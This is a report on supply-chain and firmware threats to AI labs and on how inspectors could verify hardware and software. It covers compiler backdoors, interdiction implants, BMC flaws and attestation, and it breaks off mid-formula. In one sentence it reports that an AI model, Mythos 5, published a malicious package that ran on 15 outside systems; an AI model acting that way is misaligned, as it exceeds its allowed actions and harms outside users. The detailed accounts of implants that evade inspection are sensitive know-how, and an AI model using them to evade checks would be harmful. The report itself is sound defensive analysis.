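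LiteLLM suffered a second attack on 21 October 2026. According to the company's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), an attacker used three engineers' accounts: one to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the records. An inspector checking whether releases needed a second person's approval would have found that they did. LiteLLM believes the attacker got the engineers' access tokens from the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. Keeping logs for a long time helps investigators, but the logs can also contain credentials for other systems.

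The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours. An inspection months later might find no sign of it on the lab's machines, but any credentials it stole could still be in use. After the March attack, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Cisco and Amazon's cloud division.

Careless attacks are more likely than careful ones to become public. The malware in the March version of LiteLLM was discovered because a bug made it copy itself until the machine ran out of memory, and *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* notes that it would otherwise have run silently. More careful attackers are already adapting to inspection. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes malicious packages that stayed inactive unless they detected other software that a real project would normally have loaded.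 If inspectors took such a package away and tested it alone, they would see no malicious behavior.

States also have an interest in compromising open-source packages. Amazon attributes a surge in such attacks to a North Korean group (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured security test, and that the package had run on 15 outside systems (Anadolu Agency).

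### Thompson's compiler

A cautious lab might respond by refusing ready-made packages, reading all the source code and compiling it on its own machines. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed why even this isn't enough in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). His argument concerns the compiler, the program that turns source code into an executable file.

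He started with a puzzle programmers used to set each other, which was to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program is possible, and it can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra material.

Next, he observed that a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so each version compiles the next. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to recognise a new symbol for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The first time, the source must give the number. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol. The existing compiler translates the symbol into 11, so every later version contains the number even though the source does not.

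Thompson altered a compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version once and then restored the original source. After that, compiling the clean source with the altered compiler produced another altered compiler, with no trace of the backdoor in any source code.

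Rebuilding on a clean server would have exposed SUNSPOT, but it doesn't expose an altered compiler if the same compiler is installed on that server. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." According to Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it.

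A compromised compiler is a less pressing danger to an AI lab than a poisoned package. Jia Tan came within weeks of getting a backdoor into major Linux distributions without tampering with a compiler, and most attackers will prefer the easier method. But compromised compilers matter to treaty inspectors, because a host lab might offer to compile its software in front of them to prove that the software matches its source code. This demonstration would prove very little if the lab supplied the compiler.

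### Wheeler's reply

David Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test whether a compiler's executable matches its source code. It does not require anyone to read the executable.

As a toy example, suppose that a compiler only copies source code in a particular letter case, which does not affect what a program does. The compiler under suspicion, Alpha, writes its output in lowercase. Beta, a compiler by an unrelated author, writes in capitals. Alpha's published source code is "Make Small", so an unaltered copy of Alpha is the executable "make small". An altered copy is "make small + secret", where "secret" stands for a hidden instruction that reinserts itself whenever the compiler processes Alpha's source.

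| Step | If Alpha is honest | If Alpha is altered |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the Alpha executable | make small | make small + secret |
| Alpha compiles Alpha's source | make small | make small + secret |
| Beta compiles Alpha's source | MAKE SMALL | MAKE SMALL |
| The program Beta produced compiles Alpha's source | make small | make small |
| Compare the last result with the Alpha executable | Identical | Different |

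Compiling Alpha's source with Alpha itself is a preliminary check that the compiler gives consistent results. An altered Alpha also passes this check, so recompiling with the same compiler is no use as a test. Beta then compiles Alpha's source into a program that looks different from Alpha, because Beta has its own output style, but does exactly what the source specifies. When this program compiles Alpha's source again, its output must be in small letters, as an unaltered Alpha's would be. Any remaining difference between that output and Alpha must come from something in Alpha's executable that is not in the source, or from a mistake in the test.

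In Wheeler's notation, A is the suspect compiler, s is its source code, T is the trusted compiler, and c(s, X) is the result of compiling s with X. The preliminary check is whether c(s, A) = A, and the main test is whether c(s, c(s, T)) = A. The suspect compiler is not used to produce c(s, c(s, T)), so it cannot interfere with that result.

Although T is called the "trusted" compiler, it may be slow and may even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect this particular compilation in the same way as the one in A. To hide the alteration, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in a coordinated way. Wheeler suggests making that harder by choosing a T that was written by a different author, predates A, or runs on a different kind of computer. Two rival states could each run the test with their own compiler, so neither would have to trust the other's.

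The method works only if T can compile the language in which A is written and A always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler and argued that it could extend to all the software on a machine, including the operating system.

A match shows only that the executable contains nothing that is missing from the source code. If the source contains a backdoor, the executable will contain it too, and the test will still give a match. Inspectors would also have to read the source, but they would know that it was the source for that executable.

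### What rebuilding, component lists and build records prove

Reproducible builds apply the same comparison to ordinary software. Several independent groups can compile the published source and check that their files are identical to the distributed package. Build-time malware like SUNSPOT would cause a mismatch. The groups should use different compilers where they can, because a compromised compiler they all share may insert the same hidden change into every copy.

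In the XZ case, whether a rebuild could expose the backdoor depended on which files the rebuilders started from. Distributions built XZ from the release file, which already contained the malicious script. A second group starting from that file could have obtained an identical package, backdoor included, and reported success. Starting from the public source code would have produced a clean program and exposed the difference. Arch Linux, another distribution, switched XZ to this method on 28 March 2024, the day Freund privately warned the distributions. An attacker who expected the switch would have had to put the script in the public source, where someone might have read it.

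Debian volunteers have worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade and can now reproduce the large majority of Debian's packages. PyPI and npm do not require reproducible builds, so the practice is weakest in the registries AI developers use most.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a product, usually with their version numbers. It is useful once someone has found a malicious version. On 29 March 2024, a lab with complete lists could have located every copy of the affected XZ releases within minutes. A week earlier, the version numbers on those lists would have given no cause for concern. An SBOM also covers a product, whereas the malware that reached OpenAI ran on staff devices and in a signing process. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to make SBOMs compulsory for most digital products from December 2027, but manufacturers need only list the components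 they use directly, so an SBOM could omit a package that one of those components depends on.

Signed build records describe where a package came from, including the source code and build system that produced it. SLSA, an open-source project, sets the main standard for these records and grades builds by level. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, which makes it hard to pass off a package as somebody else's. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from the signing keys. npm's built-in records reach Level 2. Publishers on npm and PyPI can choose whether to supply records.

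The malicious TanStack packages had valid records that correctly named TanStack's source code and build process, so a customer who checked the records would have found nothing wrong. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers planted code in a store of files shared between builds, and TanStack's genuine release process then picked it up and ran it. SLSA argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented this attack by keeping the builds apart. But a Level 3 record would not show that the source code was harmless, and Jia Tan could have obtained one for any code in the XZ repository.

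Build records are more useful when someone checks them. TanStack's build service had marked both runs that published the malicious packages as failed, and according to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs could have cut the exposure by hours. After the second LiteLLM attack, the build record for one of the malicious files named a source repository whose address differed from the real one by one hyphen. A program that compared the record with the expected address would have rejected the file immediately. An inspector can test whether a lab runs such checks by giving it a harmless package with a slightly wrong record.

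All these measures work best for open-source software, but the programs with the deepest access to an AI server are often closed. For example, Nvidia has published the source code of part of its Linux driver, but not of the firmware that runs on its accelerators or most of the software that AI programs use to control them. Outsiders cannot rebuild these products without the source code. The vendor can still supply an SBOM and a signed build record, but the record would point to a private repository, and the customer would have to trust the vendor's account of what the repository contains.

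Wheeler notes that a widely trusted organization could rebuild closed software without releasing its source. It would publish only a hash of each approved file, a short digital fingerprint that customers could use to check their own copies. Vendors would have to give the organization their source code and the tools and settings they use to compile it. Firmware needs such checks most if Thompson was right that hidden changes are harder to detect at lower levels of a machine. He expected a well-made change in microcode, the instructions stored inside a processor, to be almost impossible to find.

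## Hardware intercepted in shipping and the leaked NSA catalog

A lab could compile all its software from source code it had read and still run it on a server that somebody had altered before delivery. Shipping is a good time to alter a server, because it spends days or weeks in the hands of strangers. An intelligence service can intercept the server in transit, a practice called interdiction, without the manufacturer or the buyer knowing.

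### How the NSA intercepted deliveries

The clearest account of the practice is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), which a manager at the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote for the agency's internal news site. It describes how the NSA intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices and redirected them to a secret location. There the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), installed "beacon implants", devices or programs that later contact the agency. Staff then repackaged the equipment and sent it on to its original destination. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in 2014.

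One target was Syria's state telecoms company, which had ordered equipment for its internet backbone. According to The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, which surveys leaked intelligence documents on supply chains, one of the beacons "called back" several months after the company received the devices. The NSA then discovered that mobile-phone traffic crossed the same backbone, so it could collect records of who called whom, when, and from where.

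The reason for the delay is not public. The company may have left the equipment in storage, or the implant may have waited before making contact. In either case, network monitoring during those months would probably not have revealed the implant, and an inspector would have had to examine the devices themselves.

Altering one shipment is also safer for the attacker than altering a product at the factory, because no other customer can discover the implant. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept that tampering during design or manufacture is very risky and that there are many safer alternatives.

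Interdiction seems to be rare compared with ordinary hacking. According to a 2007 presentation that The Intercept cites, the NSA used supply-chain operations to reach "isolated or complex networks". A lab that disconnects the storage for its model weights from the internet creates an isolated network, so interdiction may become more attractive to attackers as the lab's other defences improve.

### Five entries in the ANT catalog

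In December 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel published a catalog of spying tools that an NSA division called ANT offered to the agency's operators. Forty-nine pages are public, and most describe one product each. The pages in NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) date from 2008 and 2009, and many list a price and whether the tool was ready.

Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked the catalog. Many people assumed it was Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked thousands of documents that year. But James Bamford, a writer on US intelligence who had full access to Snowden's archive, searched it and found no reference to the catalog.

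Dell and Apple denied working with the NSA. Cisco said it was deeply concerned, while Juniper and Huawei said they would look into possible compromises. The NSA declined to comment. Schneier's *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* quotes a Der Spiegel passage reporting no sign in the documents that the manufacturers had helped the NSA or even known what it was doing. The denials are plausible because someone who intercepts a finished product doesn't need its maker's cooperation.

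These five entries cover a firewall (a device that filters network traffic), a server, a disk and two cables.

| Catalog entry | What the catalog claims | Where the implant sits | Site check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JETPLOW | Keeps spying software on Cisco firewalls and can open a backdoor; "widely deployed" | The firewall's firmware | Comparing the stored operating system with Cisco's original |
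| DEITYBOUNCE | Installs spying software on Dell PowerEdge servers when they start; deployed | The BIOS, firmware on the main circuit board | Scanning the disks or reinstalling the operating system |
| IRATEMONK | Does the same on desktops and laptops with disks from four makers; deployed | The disk's own firmware | Reading the files on the disk, or erasing them |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | Gives radio access to a computer that has no internet connection; due in January 2009 | Inside a USB plug | Tracing the computer's network connections |
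| RAGEMASTER | Lets someone nearby see what is on a monitor; operational | Inside the monitor cable | A search for radio signals while nobody is using the implant |

JETPLOW changes the firewall's operating system only as the firewall starts up, so the stored copy can look correct. To use RAGEMASTER, an operator aims a radar beam at the cable, and the reflected signal carries the picture. RAGEMASTER has no transmitter of its own, so inspectors have no signal to detect if they sweep the room when no operator is aiming a beam.

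The catalog also includes tools for dealing with defenders who find part of an implant. IRONCHEF, for HP servers, combines altered firmware with a hidden radio device. If someone removed the spying software, operators at a nearby listening post could use IRONCHEF to find out why and reinstall it. Inspectors who ordered a lab to clean such a server might see it appear clean and leave before the operators reinstalled the software.

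According to the catalog, a person without technical training could install DEITYBOUNCE on intercepted hardware. Once its engineers had prepared the tool, the service would need only a cooperative warehouse worker or customs officer to install it.

COTTONMOUTH-I and a related network-socket implant, FIREWALK, are a problem for treaty inspectors because they communicate by radio. An inspector can trace every cable leaving a secure room, correctly report that none reaches the internet, and still miss the radio link. A small radio device would be slow to transmit terabytes of model weights, but it could carry passwords or instructions.

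### What supports the catalog and what has dated

The strongest support for the catalog concerns disks. The Intercept reports that in 2015 the Russian security firm Kaspersky announced finding malicious disk firmware from a sophisticated hacking operation it called the Equation Group. This shows that somebody had built and used the kind of tool the catalog describes, though it does not prove that the firmware was IRATEMONK. An NSA wiki page from 2007 also lists ideas for new firmware implants, including some for disks made by Seagate, one of the four makers in the IRATEMONK entry.

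More evidence came from the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group that began publishing hacking tools in 2016. The security researcher Matt Suiche noted that names in the leaked material matched names in the catalog. A forger could have copied the names, since the catalog had been public for more than two years. But some of the tools worked, and one exploited a previously unknown flaw in Cisco's firewalls that the company then had to fix.

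In a project called the NSA Playset, researchers built their own versions of several catalog devices, including implants hidden in USB and monitor cables. Their work shows that such devices can be built from ordinary parts, but it provides no evidence about where the NSA used them.

The evidence for deployment comes mostly from the catalog itself. The division that described products as "widely deployed" was promoting them to colleagues, and it gave no numbers or places. As far as is publicly known, nobody has recovered a COTTONMOUTH plug or a copy of DEITYBOUNCE from a victim's equipment. Some products were unfinished when the NSA wrote their entries. FIREWALK, for example, was a prototype.

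Much of the equipment in the catalog is obsolete. DEITYBOUNCE worked with Windows 2000, 2003 and XP on four models of Dell server, and few AI researchers still use the type of monitor cable that RAGEMASTER needed. American Megatrends, which makes BIOS firmware, told The Intercept that the industry had greatly improved its security since 2012. So the catalog is poor evidence of which modern products an intelligence service can compromise.

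The leaked catalog remains useful as a guide to where implants can sit. Servers now have "dozens of components with firmware and hundreds of active components", according to Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer quoted by The Intercept. An AI server also has firewalls in front of it, disks inside it and many cables attached, and an inspector would normally pay little attention to most of these.

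### The typewriters in the Moscow embassy

A Cold War case shows the defender's side, including how searchers missed an implant and eventually found it. From about 1976 to 1984, implants in electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad sent Soviet intelligence much of what the staff typed. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) describes Project GUNMAN, the NSA operation that uncovered them. Soviet agents most likely installed the implants while customs officials had the typewriters, which makes this an early example of interdiction. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do the work in half an hour.

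American security teams had inspected the embassy during those years, but some of their equipment dated from the 1950s and could not pick up the implants' very short radio transmissions. The implants transmitted in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations, which helped mask the signals. Operators could also switch the implants off remotely when an inspection team was nearby. The design suggested to the NSA that Soviet engineers knew which detection techniques the Americans used.

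The inspectors came close to finding the implants in 1978, when they discovered an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician also examined typewriters that year. Assuming that any implant would take its power from the machine, he X-rayed only the motor and the parts around the power switch, and found nothing. Maneki explains that the implants ran on batteries at the time, but by her dates a typewriter with a mains-powered implant had been shipped to Moscow in November 1977, so the technician may not have examined that machine.

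The breakthrough depended on a warning from an ally that had found a Soviet implant in equipment at its own embassy. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and says the implant was in a teleprinter, a machine for sending typed messages. NSA analysts studied the implant in 1983 and concluded that all but the best-trained technicians would probably miss a similar one, even if they took the equipment apart. The NSA decided to replace the U.S. embassy's electronic equipment and bring the old machines to its headquarters in Maryland.

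About 25 people took part in the search there. They X-rayed each item and compared the images with X-rays of equipment known to be sound. On 23 July 1984, a technician working alone in the evening noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits hidden inside a metal bar that looked solid. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether it was an implant, because some typewriters had memory that could explain the extra circuits. The technician later said he had been lucky, because after so many X-rays he could easily have missed it.

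### What taking the equipment away made possible

The searchers at headquarters could work for months and, unlike the security teams in Moscow, were not watched by the people who had planted the implants. They could take machines apart without having to put them back into service, and they used more than 10,000 sheets of X-ray film. The Soviets could no longer hide the implants by switching them off, because an X-ray shows a circuit whether or not it is transmitting. Engineers could also compare an altered typewriter with an unaltered one, part by part.

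Yet inspectors found most of the implants in the field, not in the equipment taken to Maryland. Six of the 44 typewriters sent back had implants. The NSA then taught people from other agencies what to look for, and visual and X-ray inspections found seven more in Moscow and three in Leningrad. Removing equipment was most useful for finding and understanding the first implant. After that, on-site inspection worked well, much as other companies could search for the SolarWinds backdoor once FireEye had described it.

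An agreement on AI security could apply this by letting inspectors choose a few machines at random and take them away, with the host state's experts present throughout. The inspectors would need to leave the lab's data behind, which might mean removing the disks and examining those on site. An identical machine collected directly from the factory is a good basis for comparison when checking for interdiction, since nobody will have tampered with it in shipping. The comparison would not reveal tampering at the factory itself.

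The chance that a random sample includes an altered machine depends heavily on how many the attacker has altered. If the NSA had picked five of those 44 typewriters at random, it would have had a 54% chance of including at least one with an implant. If one of a lab's 10,000 servers had been altered, inspectors who took away 100 at random would have a 1% chance of including it, and they would still have to recognise the implant.

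Inspectors could improve those odds by concentrating on equipment that handles the weights or controls access to them. When the NSA could obtain only 50 of the 250 typewriters the Moscow embassy needed, it replaced the ones in the most sensitive areas. But more than half of the altered typewriters in Moscow were among those it left in place, which suggests that inspectors should also examine a few machines from places they consider unimportant.

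Better purchase records would also have helped. The embassy had no central inventory, and equipment often differed from the diagrams the NSA had obtained. The State Department routinely destroyed records every two years, so the FBI could not determine when the altered typewriters had arrived or who had used them. An inspector at an AI lab can check whether the lab records each machine's serial number, delivery route and repairs, and keeps those records for as long as it keeps the machine.

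### Trackers in AI server shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers sending advanced chips to China in breach of US export rules (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, The Citizen). They used the trackers only in selected shipments under investigation. The servers came from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro and contained chips from Nvidia and AMD.

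The trackers were usually in the packaging, but in one case from 2024, people in the supply chain described large trackers on the outside of boxes of Dell servers and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. One source said officials sometimes tell a company about a tracker and sometimes install one without its knowledge.

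In 1985, US customs officers intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it under a search warrant. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) describes the use of trackers in semiconductor shipments as more recent.

These trackers transmit a server's location, and there is no indication that they could read its data or interfere with it, so reports of them are not evidence of spying on AI models. The reports do suggest that government agents can get a foreign object into an AI server shipment without the buyer's knowledge, and possibly without the manufacturer's. An agent who can hide a tracker inside a server has the physical access needed to hide a more harmful device.

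The reports also suggest that strongly motivated people can find some added devices without access to an intelligence agency's laboratory. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers, and another person had seen videos of resellers removing them. US prosecutors quoted a message in which one alleged smuggler told another to look carefully for a tracker on servers made by Quanta. But the trackers the resellers found were separate objects, some as big as a smartphone, and nobody knows how many they missed. Altered firmware adds no object, so a search like this would not reveal it.

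The political effect may matter as much. Weeks before the Reuters story, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over concerns that its chips might contain backdoors, which Nvidia strongly denied. A Chinese lab that finds an American tracker in a server has good reason to wonder what else the server contains, and the Chinese government may be less willing to admit American inspectors who bring their own equipment.

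### Seals, escorts and anonymous orders

According to Maneki, NSA staff X-rayed and dismantled every piece of replacement equipment before shipping it to Moscow in 1984, and recorded any oddities for later comparison. They coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering, and packed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not reproduce. The staples on the crates had microscopic markings, and light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened the doors. Two couriers with security clearance accompanied the cargo on a military flight to Germany, where US personnel guarded it until it could go on to Moscow.

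As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with any of the equipment. This is encouraging, although an intrusion that went undetected would have produced the same result. The NSA could check more than the seals, because it had X-rays from before the journey and examined equipment again when it came back from the field. An AI lab would benefit from doing the same for its most sensitive devices. The baseline X-ray would need to be taken at the factory, because a device could already have been altered in shipping by the time it reached the lab.

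Tamper-evident seals work only if someone inspects them properly. Maneki writes that an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship in 1984 and asked how the crew stored its encryption keys, which came in tamper-proof canisters inside special plastic bags. The sailor in charge praised the bags as ideal for fish bait. He had also taken all the keys out of their canister at once, which defeated its purpose. The NSA later set up a branch to train its customers.

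By the time an inspector visits, the lab will usually have thrown away the shipping boxes and their seals, so the inspector can only check whether staff compared each seal with a photograph from the factory and recorded the result. Seals on the server's case last longer, but technicians break them whenever they replace a part. Two states that distrust each other could each apply their own seals and keep the details secret, so that neither could open a case and replace the other's seal unnoticed.

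Escorted transport addresses interdiction more directly because it denies the attacker time alone with the equipment. It is practical for a few racks of servers that will hold model weights, but much less so for every replacement disk and cable over several years. An escort also cannot prevent tampering before the journey begins. According to a note The Intercept found on an internal US intelligence wiki, France's foreign intelligence service supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could access everything on them by 2004. The note relies on a source with only indirect access. If it is right, guards on the delivery would have been protecting equipment supplied by the service that wanted to spy through it.

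Anonymous purchasing is meant to keep an attacker from knowing which parcel to intercept. Citing a 2013 slide, The Intercept describes another operation in which NSA analysts first worked out in detail how the target bought hardware. The agency then intercepted a Chinese manufacturer's equipment that was meant for a network carrying classified phone calls. A lab can make its purchases harder to trace by buying keyboards, cables and small network devices from ordinary shops chosen at random, or by ordering through a large company that receives many similar parcels.

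It cannot easily buy thousands of advanced AI chips this way, because only a few companies supply them and the size of the order would reveal the buyer. Secrecy would also conflict with many proposed AI agreements, which are meant to let each state know where the other's chips are. US investigators look for unexplained shipments to unnamed customers when they place their trackers. The sensible compromise is to declare and escort the AI servers and buy the less conspicuous equipment anonymously.

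Inspectors would need similar protection for their own instruments, which must pass through the host state's customs. The NSA avoided Soviet customs inspection in 1984 by sending its crates as diplomatic cargo. But a host state might reasonably refuse to let sealed foreign electronics into its most sensitive labs unexamined, since the instruments could contain implants too. The two states could buy several identical instruments together, let each side choose some at random to take apart, and keep the rest under both sides' seals until the inspection.

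## Firmware that outlasts reinstallation and reports on itself

An escort can stop anyone from altering a server on its way to a lab, but an intruder can still change the firmware later over the lab's network. The change may last as long as the server, because the usual remedy for a hacked computer, erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system, leaves the firmware as it was. Security companies have recovered firmware implants from victims' machines several times, so there is better evidence for them than for most of the products in the NSA's catalog.

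### The computers inside an AI server

An AI server contains many small computers besides its main processors. Most have their own processor and memory, and all of them run firmware. The boot firmware, which starts the server, runs on the main processor instead, but it also has its own storage.

| Component | Where its firmware sits | What altered firmware could read or change |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | A memory chip on the main board | The screen, keyboard, power and choice of start-up disk; on some models, part of the server's memory |
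| Boot firmware | Another memory chip on the main board | The operating system as it loads, and so anything that runs later |
| Disk | The disk's own circuit board and areas of the disk closed to users | Any file on the disk, unless the server encrypts it first |
| Network card | The card | All traffic through the card; the server's memory too, unless the processor restricts access |
| Accelerator | The accelerator's board, with some parts supplied by its driver | The model weights and calculations in the accelerator's memory |

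A typical AI server has eight accelerators and about as many network cards, so a lab with 1,000 servers has around 20,000 copies of firmware to track. Power supplies and other minor parts add more.

The BMC deserves the most attention because it can control the rest of the server. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk on BMC security, describes it as a separate machine with its own processor, storage, Linux system and user accounts. It starts as soon as the server has mains power. An administrator who logs in to it can send keystrokes to the server, start the server from a disk image of their choice and update its firmware. In 2019, researchers showed that one widely used BMC, HPE's iLO 4, could read and write a 16-megabyte section of the server's memory without the operating system detecting it. This is harder on some newer boards, and the right processor settings can block it.

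Many boards also let the BMC share the server's main network port. An inspector tracing cables would then see only one, and whoever wrote the port's network rules may have considered only the server. A separate management cable doesn't prove that the BMC uses only that cable, because on several makes an administrator can switch the BMC to the shared port with a command. IAPS lists management networks among the routes an intruder could use to take model weights out of a data centre, so inspectors should check what the BMC can reach through both ports.

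### From power-on to the operating system

A server starts in roughly this order:

1. When someone connects the power cable, the BMC starts from its own memory chip.
2. When an administrator switches the server on, the main processor runs the boot firmware, which prepares the memory and looks for disks and cards.
3. The boot firmware runs small start-up programs stored on some of the cards. On Dell servers, it can also run software that the BMC supplies.
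4. The boot firmware reads a loader from the disk, and the loader starts the operating system.
5. The operating system loads its drivers, some of which send further firmware to their devices, and then starts the lab's security software.

Reinstalling the operating system replaces only the code that runs in the last two steps. The earlier code stays the same and runs first, so altered firmware can tamper with a fresh operating system before any security software starts.

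In 2018, the security company ESET discovered LoJax, which its news site, WeLiveSecurity (2018), called the first boot-firmware implant found in a real attack. ESET attributed it to Sednit, the group that the US Justice Department had blamed for hacking the Democratic National Committee. The attackers had added a module to a victim's boot firmware solely to put their malware back on the Windows disk at every start.

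LoJax could survive even a new disk because it was stored in the boot firmware, on a chip soldered to the main board. To remove it, the owner had to rewrite that chip with clean firmware made for the same model of board, or replace the board. ESET confirmed only one successful installation, although Sednit had used other parts of LoJax against a few government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

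LoJax wasn't the first such implant in use. In 2022, Kaspersky described CosmicStrand, which attackers seem to have used since the end of 2016. Some victims may have received it in parts they bought online. In 2017, a security researcher would have had good reason to believe, wrongly, that boot-firmware implants existed only in conference talks. *New UEFI Rootkit* (Schneier, 2022) quotes an article that calls this kind of firmware "highly opaque" and difficult to inspect.

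The Equation Group installed its disk implants with two modules, apparently from 2010 and 2013, that rewrote the disk's firmware, according to Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015). The older module worked on six categories of disk and the newer one on twelve, covering most of the large makers. The altered firmware survived formatting and reinstallation, and it gave the attackers a storage area hidden from the computer. Replacing the disk would have removed it, but would not remove LoJax. Kaspersky found the modules at only a few of the group's more than 500 known victims, which suggests that the attackers saved them for the most valuable targets, and a leading AI lab could well be one.

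### Checks that rely on the suspect firmware

An inspector usually checks firmware by asking for its version number. The firmware itself supplies the number, so altered firmware can supply a false one.

iLOBleed, an implant in HPE's iLO 4, did exactly that. Amnpardaz, a security firm in Tehran, announced it in December 2021 after investigating several attacks on Iranian organisations since 2020. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), the implant was disguised as an ordinary part of the iLO firmware. When an administrator tried to install an update, Eclypsium, a firmware security company, explains, the implant blocked it and reported success. The administrator then saw the new version number on the management page, while the old firmware and the implant stayed in place.

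The attackers used this access to erase the servers' disks, and they set the implant to keep erasing them in case someone reinstalled the system. Amnpardaz thought this was careless because it drew attention to an expensive tool. An intruder who wanted model weights would have good reason to avoid detection.

The look of the management page revealed the implant. HPE had redesigned the page, but the attackers had copied the old design, so an infected server displayed a recent version number on an outdated page. Hulshof also notes this mistake in *DIVD-2021-00039*, a Dutch non-profit's case file. Inspectors can't count on it, and in *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*, Critical Insight expected the attackers to correct it quickly once it was public.

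HPE (2022) linked the implant to a flaw it had patched in 2017 and said that iLO 5, the next generation, was not affected. The Record reported that nobody had established how the attackers first installed the implant. However they did so, prompt patching would have helped only beforehand. An inspector who reviewed the lab's update records afterwards would have found that an administrator had applied the update and that the server appeared to be updated.

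An inspector who doesn't trust the version number could copy the firmware out and examine it. According to Critical Insight, HPE gave its customers no normal way to do this, so Amnpardaz's researchers had to find another. Amnpardaz later offered a tool that copies iLO firmware and compares it with known good versions (described in Padvish's *What is iLO?*). Such a tool is useful against implants that weren't designed to evade it. But if the copy comes through the controller's own software, a better implant could return a clean copy.

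Disks have the same weakness. Kaspersky explained in 2015 that the commands for checking and rewriting disk firmware depend on that firmware, so a computer cannot verify it. The company advised throwing a suspect disk away.

### BMC flaws from 2024 to 2026

Recent flaws in BMCs have given intruders several ways to alter firmware. Eclypsium disclosed one in March 2025, in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware. It lets an attacker take full control of a BMC over the network without a password. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added it to the list of flaws that attackers have used, and according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first BMC flaw on that list. According to The Stack, the flaw affected servers from makers including Asus, Gigabyte, HPE and Lenovo, so labs that had chosen different brands to avoid depending on one supplier may have had the same flaw in all of them.

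Eclypsium, which sells products to address BMC compromise, says that an intruder in the BMC can tamper with the boot firmware and damage the hardware with excess voltage. It also claims that network monitoring cannot detect such an intruder. That is overstated, because the BMC's traffic still passes through network equipment that the lab can monitor.

Supermicro's flaws are more troubling for inspectors because they were in the check that should stop a BMC from accepting altered firmware, by rejecting any update without the company's signature. In January 2025, Supermicro patched a flaw that allowed an altered update to pass. Researchers at the security firm Binarly got around the patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Ivanov (2025), writing for Binarly, reported that the second flaw also defeated the BMC's root of trust, the component whose result the other start-up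 checks depend on. Supermicro issued new patches, and Binarly got around those as well. Supermicro released a third set in January 2026, and Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concluded that it worked.

An inspector who visited in October 2025 could have found the latest firmware installed and the root of trust switched on, and rated the server highly, even though Binarly could still have run its own code on it. There is no sign that criminals or spies exploited the flaws before Binarly did. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the official record of one of the flaws, listed no known exploitation in September 2025. But an attack that leaves a valid-looking update behind is unlikely to be noticed soon.

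Ivanov had two reservations about the final patches. Supermicro was still signing updates with the same keys, and on one of the boards, the new checks ran in a less protected part of the BMC, where an intruder with full control of its software might switch them off.

Moore's work suggests that many more flaws remain to be found. His team examined 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, using AI models to read much of the code, and confirmed 123 flaws, 23 of them critical or high-risk. In a sample of about 130,000 devices on companies' internal networks, the share known to be easy for an intruder to take over without a password rose from 8.3% to 29.2% once Moore counted the new flaws.

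Most of the 123 flaws require a valid login, and Moore found it difficult to get from control of the BMC to its firmware, and more difficult still to get from there to the main system. Inspectors can do a lot to stop attackers from logging in, because it takes only minutes to check whether a device still has the maker's default password, which anyone can find in the manual. Moore's team saw more than 3,000 devices that still had theirs.

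### Measured boot and attestation step by step

Attestation, a device's signed report of its firmware and software, is the main defense against false version numbers. It relies on measured boot, in which each piece of start-up code computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the next piece before running it.

The first measurement comes from code that nobody can change, usually in permanent memory inside a chip. It takes a hash of the boot firmware and sends it to a security chip, which may be a separate part or a protected section of a processor. The boot firmware then does the same for the loader, and the loader for the operating system. The security chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds:

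new value = H(old value ‖ H(next piece of code))

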